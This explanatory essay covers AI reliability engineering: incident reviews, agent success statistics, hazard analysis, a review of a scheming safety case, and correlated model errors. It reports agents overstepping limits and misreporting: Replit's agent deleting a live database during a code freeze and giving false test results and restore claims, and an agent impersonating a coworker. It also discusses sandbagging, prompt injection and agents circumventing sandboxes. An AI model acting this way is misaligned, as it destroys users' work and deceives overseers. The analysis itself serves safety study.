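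Anthropic has published two reviews of this kind. The first, from September 2025, describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse. The second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more in products that include Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

| Where the fault lay | What users noticed | Time before a fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|
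| Routing of requests, August 2025 | Worse answers | 30 days |
| A server setting, August 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | 8 days |
| The code that picks each next word, August 2025 | Worse answers | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Default reasoning effort, March 2026 | Less intelligent answers | 34 days |
| Clearing of old reasoning, March 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
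| A limit on the length of replies, April 2026 | Worse code | 4 days |

Several of these faults resemble the outages at Amazon and Cloudflare, in which a routine change exposed a dormant fault. The routing fault affected few requests until 29 August, when engineers changed how they spread work across servers. In the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests to that model went to the wrong servers. The third fault was in a compiler, which sometimes dropped the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

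Unlike Cloudflare's crash, these faults produced no error message. Anthropic tries changes on small groups first and runs standard tests, but the damage barely showed in the 2025 tests, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained, but at first their complaints looked like the usual ones. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different computers, so the reports did not point to any one cause.

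Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service. Seven months later, its tests again proved too narrow. The fault that cleared Claude's reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff and the public were using different versions of Claude Code.

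The length limit was a short instruction in Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. It passed weeks of testing, and a 3% drop on one measure appeared only in a broader set of tests run after users complained. Engineers are used to treating text like this as documentation, but here it changed the product just as code would. Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Semi-Executable Stack* that prompts and workflows now need engineering in their own right. Anthropic says it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and release risky changes gradually.

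Outsiders can sometimes do the monitoring. Stella Laurenzo, a user, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's review does not confirm everything she reported, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms in the two accounts matched closely.

The two reviews suggest that publishing a review is easier than building a test that can detect a slightly worse model. They don't show that Anthropic ignored its own lessons, since the later faults were in a different part of its products. They are also poor evidence about how Anthropic compares with its rivals, because a company that publishes no reviews leaves its faults off the public record.

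### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s, limits each person and program to what the job requires. A payroll program, for example, can read salaries but can't delete patient records. This limits the damage a mistake can do, though it doesn't prevent mistakes.

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes the incident from published reports. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had repeated some of his instructions in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. It also reportedly filled the application with 4,000 invented users and produced false test results.

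Navneet and Chandra blame both the agent and how it was deployed. The agent could write directly to the live system, which was not separated from the one for experiments, and no person had to approve a deletion. The code freeze was only an instruction in a prompt, which a model may not follow. If the agent's account had had read-only access to the live database, no output from the model could have deleted anything in it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was separating test databases from live ones.

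The agent had also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. An agent's account of its own actions is therefore poor evidence for an incident review, so reviewers need records that the agent can't write to.

Excess access can also do harm that is harder to notice. In a test described by Wang and colleagues, an agent had to use a simulated company's chat system to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent was logged in as an administrator, so it could rename accounts, which an ordinary user could not do. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

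Some tasks, however, need dangerous permissions. An agent that handles refunds, for example, must be able to send money. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in simulated customer service for every model they tested. A company can still limit the damage by capping the size of each refund. If an agent makes 1,000 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong, a $200 cap keeps the cost of its mistakes to at most $2,000 on an average day. Without the cap, a single refund with a misplaced decimal point could cost more than that.

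Another option is to have a person approve each risky step. This works only if the software blocks the step until the person approves it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to get from the user. The person also has to read each request, and someone who approves 200 harmless requests a day may well approve a harmful one without reading it.

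### Repeating a success

Most tests of AI agents report an average success rate. An agent that completes 66 tasks out of 100 might always succeed on the same 66, or it might have a 66% chance of succeeding on each task. The first kind of agent is much more useful, because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by having each model attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. The tasks included changing bookings, updating insurance claims and granting employees access to programs. A separate program checked the final records, and an attempt passed only if the model had made all the right changes and no others.

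| Model | Average success | Tasks completed all 20 times | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

The last column follows from the other two. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 3,500. It actually did so on nearly half the tasks, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3's average is only nine percentage points lower, but it failed at least once on more than four-fifths of the tasks, which makes it much harder to rely on.

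Even a perfect test score is limited evidence of reliability, and the arithmetic is the same for AI agents as for any other software. If an agent succeeds at a task 20 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than 14% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row.

Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but retrying is useful only if somebody knows which attempt succeeded. In real work, each failed attempt may also leave a wrong booking behind. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that retries waste time and computing power when tasks are long. For these reasons, it treats success on a single attempt as a central measure.

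Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from success. They score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. They also measured whether an agent copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its errors do.

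In tests of 15 models released over about two years, up to mid-2026, overall reliability improved much less than the average success rate. Consistency remained modest. Many models handled a broken tool well but did worse when the same request was reworded. The models' stated confidence became more accurate, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

These results come from 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, each attempted five times, so they are a rough measure of a narrow range of work. Rabanser and colleagues want companies to set minimum scores that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to real use, with stricter minimums for agents that act without supervision. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be good enough when someone checks its work, but not when nobody does.

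### A hundred steps in a row

Long tasks give errors more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and must get 100 steps right, it finishes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its tasks. This calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't make errors at other steps more or less likely, and that nobody corrects errors. The result can be very different if either assumption is false.

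| Assumption | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, never corrected | 37% |
| The agent corrects half its errors | 61% |
| The agent corrects nine errors in ten | 90% |
| No corrections, but all errors fall in one-tenth of the tasks | 90% |

In the last row, the agent gets 10% of steps wrong in the hard tasks and none in the rest. Its average over all steps is still 99%, but the errors are concentrated in tasks that would have failed anyway.

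In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested the formula on nine models in more than 10,000 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell with task length roughly as the formula predicts. But the errors were not independent. In long runs, the models got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last, and they rarely recovered after a first mistake. The tasks were artificial and the models old or small, so today's agents should do much better at each step. Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks are also hard to follow. An accuracy of 61% per step implies about 2% success after eight steps, but the paper gives 42%.

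Wang and colleagues studied failed runs to see why agents' mistakes go uncorrected. Half of the mistakes appeared in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, information available to the agents, such as a search result or a message from another agent, contradicted the mistake before the run ended. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The study can't show how often agents correct their mistakes, because a run in which an agent did so would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

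The findings still suggest where checks would help. Wang and colleagues think a separate reviewer that reads the evidence the agent neglected would catch many of these mistakes, as would comparing the agent's beliefs with the actual state of its environment. Li and colleagues' results also support such checks. Averaged across models, about 80% of the failures they classified came from problems with tools, including cases where an action failed and the agent continued as if it had worked. Some checks, such as whether a booking exists, need only a few lines of ordinary code.

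The ordinary software around a model can fail too. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of one set of 58 failed runs, a content filter had cut off the lead agent, and the surrounding program had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Earlier labellers of these runs had mostly blamed one of the other agents.

### Hazard analysis

In hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, trace how each could come about, and write requirements that prevent it. In Nancy Leveson's version, STPA, they first map who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back, then work out how each action could be unsafe. For an AI agent that renews prescriptions, they might identify the following:

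| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | A patient runs out of insulin |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The agent renews a drug that a doctor has stopped |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent renews a dose before the blood test that should set it |
| It ends too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps renewing a short course of steroids |

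Engineers then look for causes. The agent might renew a stopped drug because the doctor's note arrived late, because the note never loaded, or because the model overlooked it. To guard against the last two causes, engineers require a simple program to load the current drug list and block the renewal of any drug that isn't on it. If the list doesn't load, the program blocks all renewals and alerts a pharmacist. Late notes need a separate rule about how quickly doctors' changes must reach the list.

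This suits AI well because it doesn't require anyone to explain why the model overlooked the note. It also catches errors in the specification, which testing against that specification can't. Asking when the 737 MAX's nose should *not* go down would have led engineers to ask what happens when a sensor is wrong. The main weakness is that engineers can guard only against hazards they have thought of.

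### An outside review of a safety case

The results of a hazard analysis can go into a safety case, the kind of written argument that the National Research Council recommended. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

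1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a model is incapable of scheming, by the standards of industries such as aviation. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised the safety case's clear structure but found its claims imprecise. It did not define "severe harm" or specify whether the system included the tools and memory a model might have in use. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

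They also disputed the first step, which assumes that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm and that an AI would therefore need exceptional stealth to do so. CrowdStrike's engineers caused billions of dollars of damage with one faulty file and no stealth. Knight Capital is a weaker example. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, which is less than the $1 billion the reviewers adopted as a threshold for severe harm.

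DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that a saboteur would have to hide an intention as well as a fault. But if ordinary checks let an honest mistake through, a deliberate fault that looks like one might need little hiding. The reviewers add that unreliability could also cause severe harm without any scheming, and this safety case does not clearly cover that.

On the second step, they judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does poorly on these particular tasks. Support was weak for the claim that matters, that the model would be incapable in real use, because the tests covered few situations and nothing ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. They concluded that for a decision with such high stakes, reviewers need evidence about how the company builds and oversees its models, in addition to tests of behaviour.

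Some of this criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or written it as research. They say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they could find those gaps only because DeepMind published its argument.

Reviews like this also have to keep pace with the models. This one took about four person-months and was published in April 2026, after Google had released newer versions of Gemini. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state which observations would show it no longer held, because it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of them.

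## Where do the lessons from software stop applying to AI?

Engineers who keep software running usually assume that someone can state what a program should do, that tests resemble real use, and that a backup will fail at a different time from the main system. They also assume that people can take over in an emergency and that the software protecting everything else is sound. These assumptions don't always hold even for ordinary software. The 737 MAX had a flawed specification, and Microsoft's test traffic differed from its real traffic. Most of the assumptions hold less well for AI, though the difference is much smaller when a model does one narrow job than when it does whatever a user asks.

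### Defining a failure

An agent that issues refunds fails if it pays the wrong amount. But people also ask general-purpose models whether to forgive a brother or how blunt to be in a reference letter, and no document defines the right answers to those questions. A company can publish principles for its model, but someone still has to judge whether each answer follows them, and careful judges will sometimes disagree.

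Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that nobody can quantify AI failures the way site reliability engineers quantify software failures when they set error budgets. Models are so large, and their outputs vary so much, that they fail in new ways, and it is hard to decide how much of each kind of failure to tolerate. Engineers also gain confidence in ordinary software by studying its design, but a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns.

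She also objected to treating alignment (making an AI's goals match human values) as safety. She argued that alignment is one more requirement, and that a system can meet all its requirements and still hurt people. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, while a separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve hard.

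Khlaaf proposes assessing AI with methods from system safety engineering, especially the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. Assessors first define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, which she calls its operational design domain. A self-driving car, for example, might be fit for a motorway in clear weather but not for a city in snow. The assessors then list the hazards within that domain, rate each for severity and likelihood, add safeguards and rate the hazards again. A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each use, just as aviation regulators certify each aircraft design separately.

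Her method still needs a likelihood for every hazard, which she leaves others to estimate. But it narrows the problem from how often a model fails at everything, which nobody can say, to how often it fails at a specific task. A hospital can find out, for example, how often a model misses skin cancer in its own patients, including those with dark skin, whom the training images may have underrepresented.

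For tasks this narrow, her claim about quantification seems too strong. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard readings, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI support than without it.

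Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners and identified statistical evidence as one of four ways their organisations establish trust. One architect of driver-assistance systems aims for less than one failure in 100 million hours. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure. A million cars driving an hour a day would need about ten months to accumulate those hours, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

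### Inputs that nobody planned for

Next month's mammograms will look much like last month's, but users keep inventing new requests for general-purpose models. Agents also read emails and web pages written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them for the agent to follow, an attack called prompt injection.

An average failure rate is a poor guide to risk when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose that one phrasing in a million makes an agent reveal a confidential file. A test of 100,000 random phrasings has about a 90% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Attackers can exploit rare faults in ordinary programs too, but a good patch removes the fault completely. Retraining a model usually makes a bad response rarer, but doesn't guarantee that the next rewording will fail.

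Even harmless changes to an input can alter a model's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 whether programs were vulnerable. Trivial renaming in the code changed its answer in about one case in six. GPT-4 is an old model, but Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request still caused problems for many models in 2026.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results can overstate how well they will behave in use.

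### Models that make the same mistakes

A bank might ask a second company's model to check the first one's work, much as an airliner has a second engine. The second model helps less if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often that happens, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if they guessed at random |
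|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and their errors were again correlated. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly known link between them.

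Random guessing is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are tempting and would attract people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair of models' shared wrong answers with how often other models chose the same answers to the same questions. The 38 models in the study still shared more failures than this predicted. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most as for the most similar pairs. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore measure how differently two models behave, because the supplier's name is weak evidence of that difference.

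Different models' errors seem to be even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This probably overstates the models' similarity, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer that it would also have given. Suppose a judge and the model it grades are both wrong on the same 15% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks wrong answers as correct on 9% of all questions.

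Voting among models has the same weakness. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on its test, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that all three models in a panel sometimes gave the same wrong answer, and a doctor would be most inclined to trust a panel when its models agree.

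Voting among programs can still be worthwhile even when they tend to fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of the 48 programs that qualified, 27 never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had the same geometric mistake, even across different programming languages and models from different companies. Voting among three programs nonetheless cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it.

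Ghanem proposes a way to test whether a checker is independent of the model it checks. Testers measure the share of the model's own flaws that the checker misses, then divide it by the share it misses among flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently. If the checker misses 40% of the model's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 4, so it misses four times as many of the model's flaws as it would if the two failed independently.

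Tools that don't learn from data, such as programs that scan code for known kinds of mistakes, can restore independent checking for the faults they cover. Human reviewers can too, but they are no longer independent if they read the model's assessment before forming their own opinion.

### Will people still be able to take over?

Hospitals can return to paper during an outage because nurses still know how to use it. The equivalent for AI is a person who can do the work unaided. The best evidence on whether people keep that ability comes from colonoscopies.

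Experienced doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. Sánchez reports that they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

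A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before the period and 30.0% after it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by then, while the Polish ones were still using it on other patients, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%.

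The Polish study is the better guide to what happens when an AI service fails without warning, because the doctors who have to take over will have been using AI until it failed.

People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding mistakes in code, which is the skill they would need to supervise an AI. The AI group was not significantly faster. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), participants who asked the AI to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. However, participants chose how to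 use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more capable to begin with.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews similar experiments and finds effects in both directions. In one with about 1,000 school pupils, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers had no detectable loss. In another experiment, people who practised empathetic conversation while an AI coached them improved substantially. Fan concludes that results seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, and that nobody has shown an effect on the whole population.

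*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, supports the same conclusion. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite competitions.

Even people who keep their skills may be poor replacements for a model that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that relied on such a model would lose accuracy whenever the model failed, even if its doctors had stayed in practice.

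For programming, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod predict that people will lose their knowledge of the code and the skill to repair it, and will have no alternative when AI cannot do the task. They offer no measurements, but the prediction is plausible for code that no person wrote or has read closely.

### Confining AI with ordinary software

Companies usually run an AI agent inside a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, and use other programs to record what it does. The sandbox, the permission system and the monitor are software too, with the same kinds of faults as other software. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod worry that engineers are confining AI trained to find vulnerabilities with "flawed mechanisms developed over previous decades".

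A ship's bulkheads only have to hold back water, which doesn't search for weak points, whereas a capable agent might search for them in whatever contains it. It would not need to be malicious, because an agent can treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" got around its problem using permissions it already had. Models can now exploit flaws in the software too, as Anthropic showed with one in Linux, which many sandboxes run on.

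Faults in the surrounding software can also cause harm when the model works properly. Khlaaf describes a self-driving system in which a calculation produced "not a number", a special value for undefined results. This value reached the code that handled the speed limit, and the car could accelerate uncontrollably.

The older lessons apply well to confining an AI. The software that confines an AI can be much smaller than the AI, and engineers can prove properties of small programs, as they did for the seL4 kernel. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod want proofs that a hypervisor, the program that keeps separate systems apart on one computer, can contain an untrusted AI. They cite Amazon's work on verifying its hypervisor as a sign of progress.

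Even a perfect sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing the access that its task requires.

### A few suppliers for everyone

AI services are also becoming a shared dependency, as cloud computing did before them. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of language model use among American businesses that build products on such models.

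These figures measure use rather than dependence, and many users could do without AI for a day. Dependence grows as companies remove the older way of working. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (Feng, Damevski and Santos, 2026) argues that more people can now produce software, but they do so with models and platforms that a few companies control and that users can't inspect or repair. The paper draws on a single panel discussion, so it is more useful for its argument than as a measurement.

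AI services fail in many of the same ways as other software. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were down or badly disrupted for more than four hours. OpenAI said a new monitoring program had overloaded the system that manages its servers. Tests had missed the problem because it appeared only in large groups of servers. Stored name-lookup records kept the services working at first, so the rollout continued, and the overload then blocked engineers from the system they needed to undo the rollout. In November 2025, the Cloudflare outage cut off many users of ChatGPT and Claude, rival services that both relied on Cloudflare's network.

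A rival AI service can also be an unreliable backup. On 4 June 2024, Claude and the search service Perplexity failed while ChatGPT was down. Users switching from ChatGPT may have overloaded them, though nobody has confirmed this.

Financial regulators have warned about both kinds of common failure. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries, listed reliance on a few AI suppliers among its main concerns. A survey that month by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the three outside model suppliers firms named most often made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk.

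A second supplier helps with only one of these problems. It can keep a bank's AI running when the first supplier has an outage, and switching models is often easier than switching databases. A bank can also keep an open model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. But switching doesn't help if both models misjudge the same loan.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker ones from the same company. Using more suppliers therefore did not remove the main cause of shared failures. The paper proposes that regulators check how similarly the models in use behave, as well as testing each one. Real markets have rules and strategies that the simulation left out, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

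### What AI makes easier

In some ways AI is easier to make reliable than the people it works alongside. A company can copy a model and test it on a scale that would be impossible with doctors. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 cases, the company needs about 30,000 cases without a serious error. If each case takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies can finish in five hours, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need about six years. Someone or something still has to judge the 30,000 answers, and the company should repeat the test after retraining the model.

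Corrections also spread faster among AI models than among people. When one surgeon learns from a mistake, the others don't automatically learn from it, but a company can retrain a model and replace every copy. A bad update spreads just as fast, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did, so this advantage depends on staged rollouts and quick rollbacks.

AI can take over some of the checking too. Ghanem reports that in a 2025 DARPA contest, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities planted in real software and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws. The average cost was $152 per task. An AI-written proof is the strongest answer to shared mistakes, because the small program that checks it is not an AI and doesn't share the model's blind spots.

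Ghanem would therefore let AI work unsupervised on some tasks, depending on how serious and reversible a mistake would be, how quickly someone must act, how easily others can verify the result, and whether an attacker might interfere. For example, an AI might search a test copy of a hospital's system for flaws on its own but need approval to change the live system. People would still decide what the system is for, answer for the consequences, and be able to stop it even if every automatic check fails.
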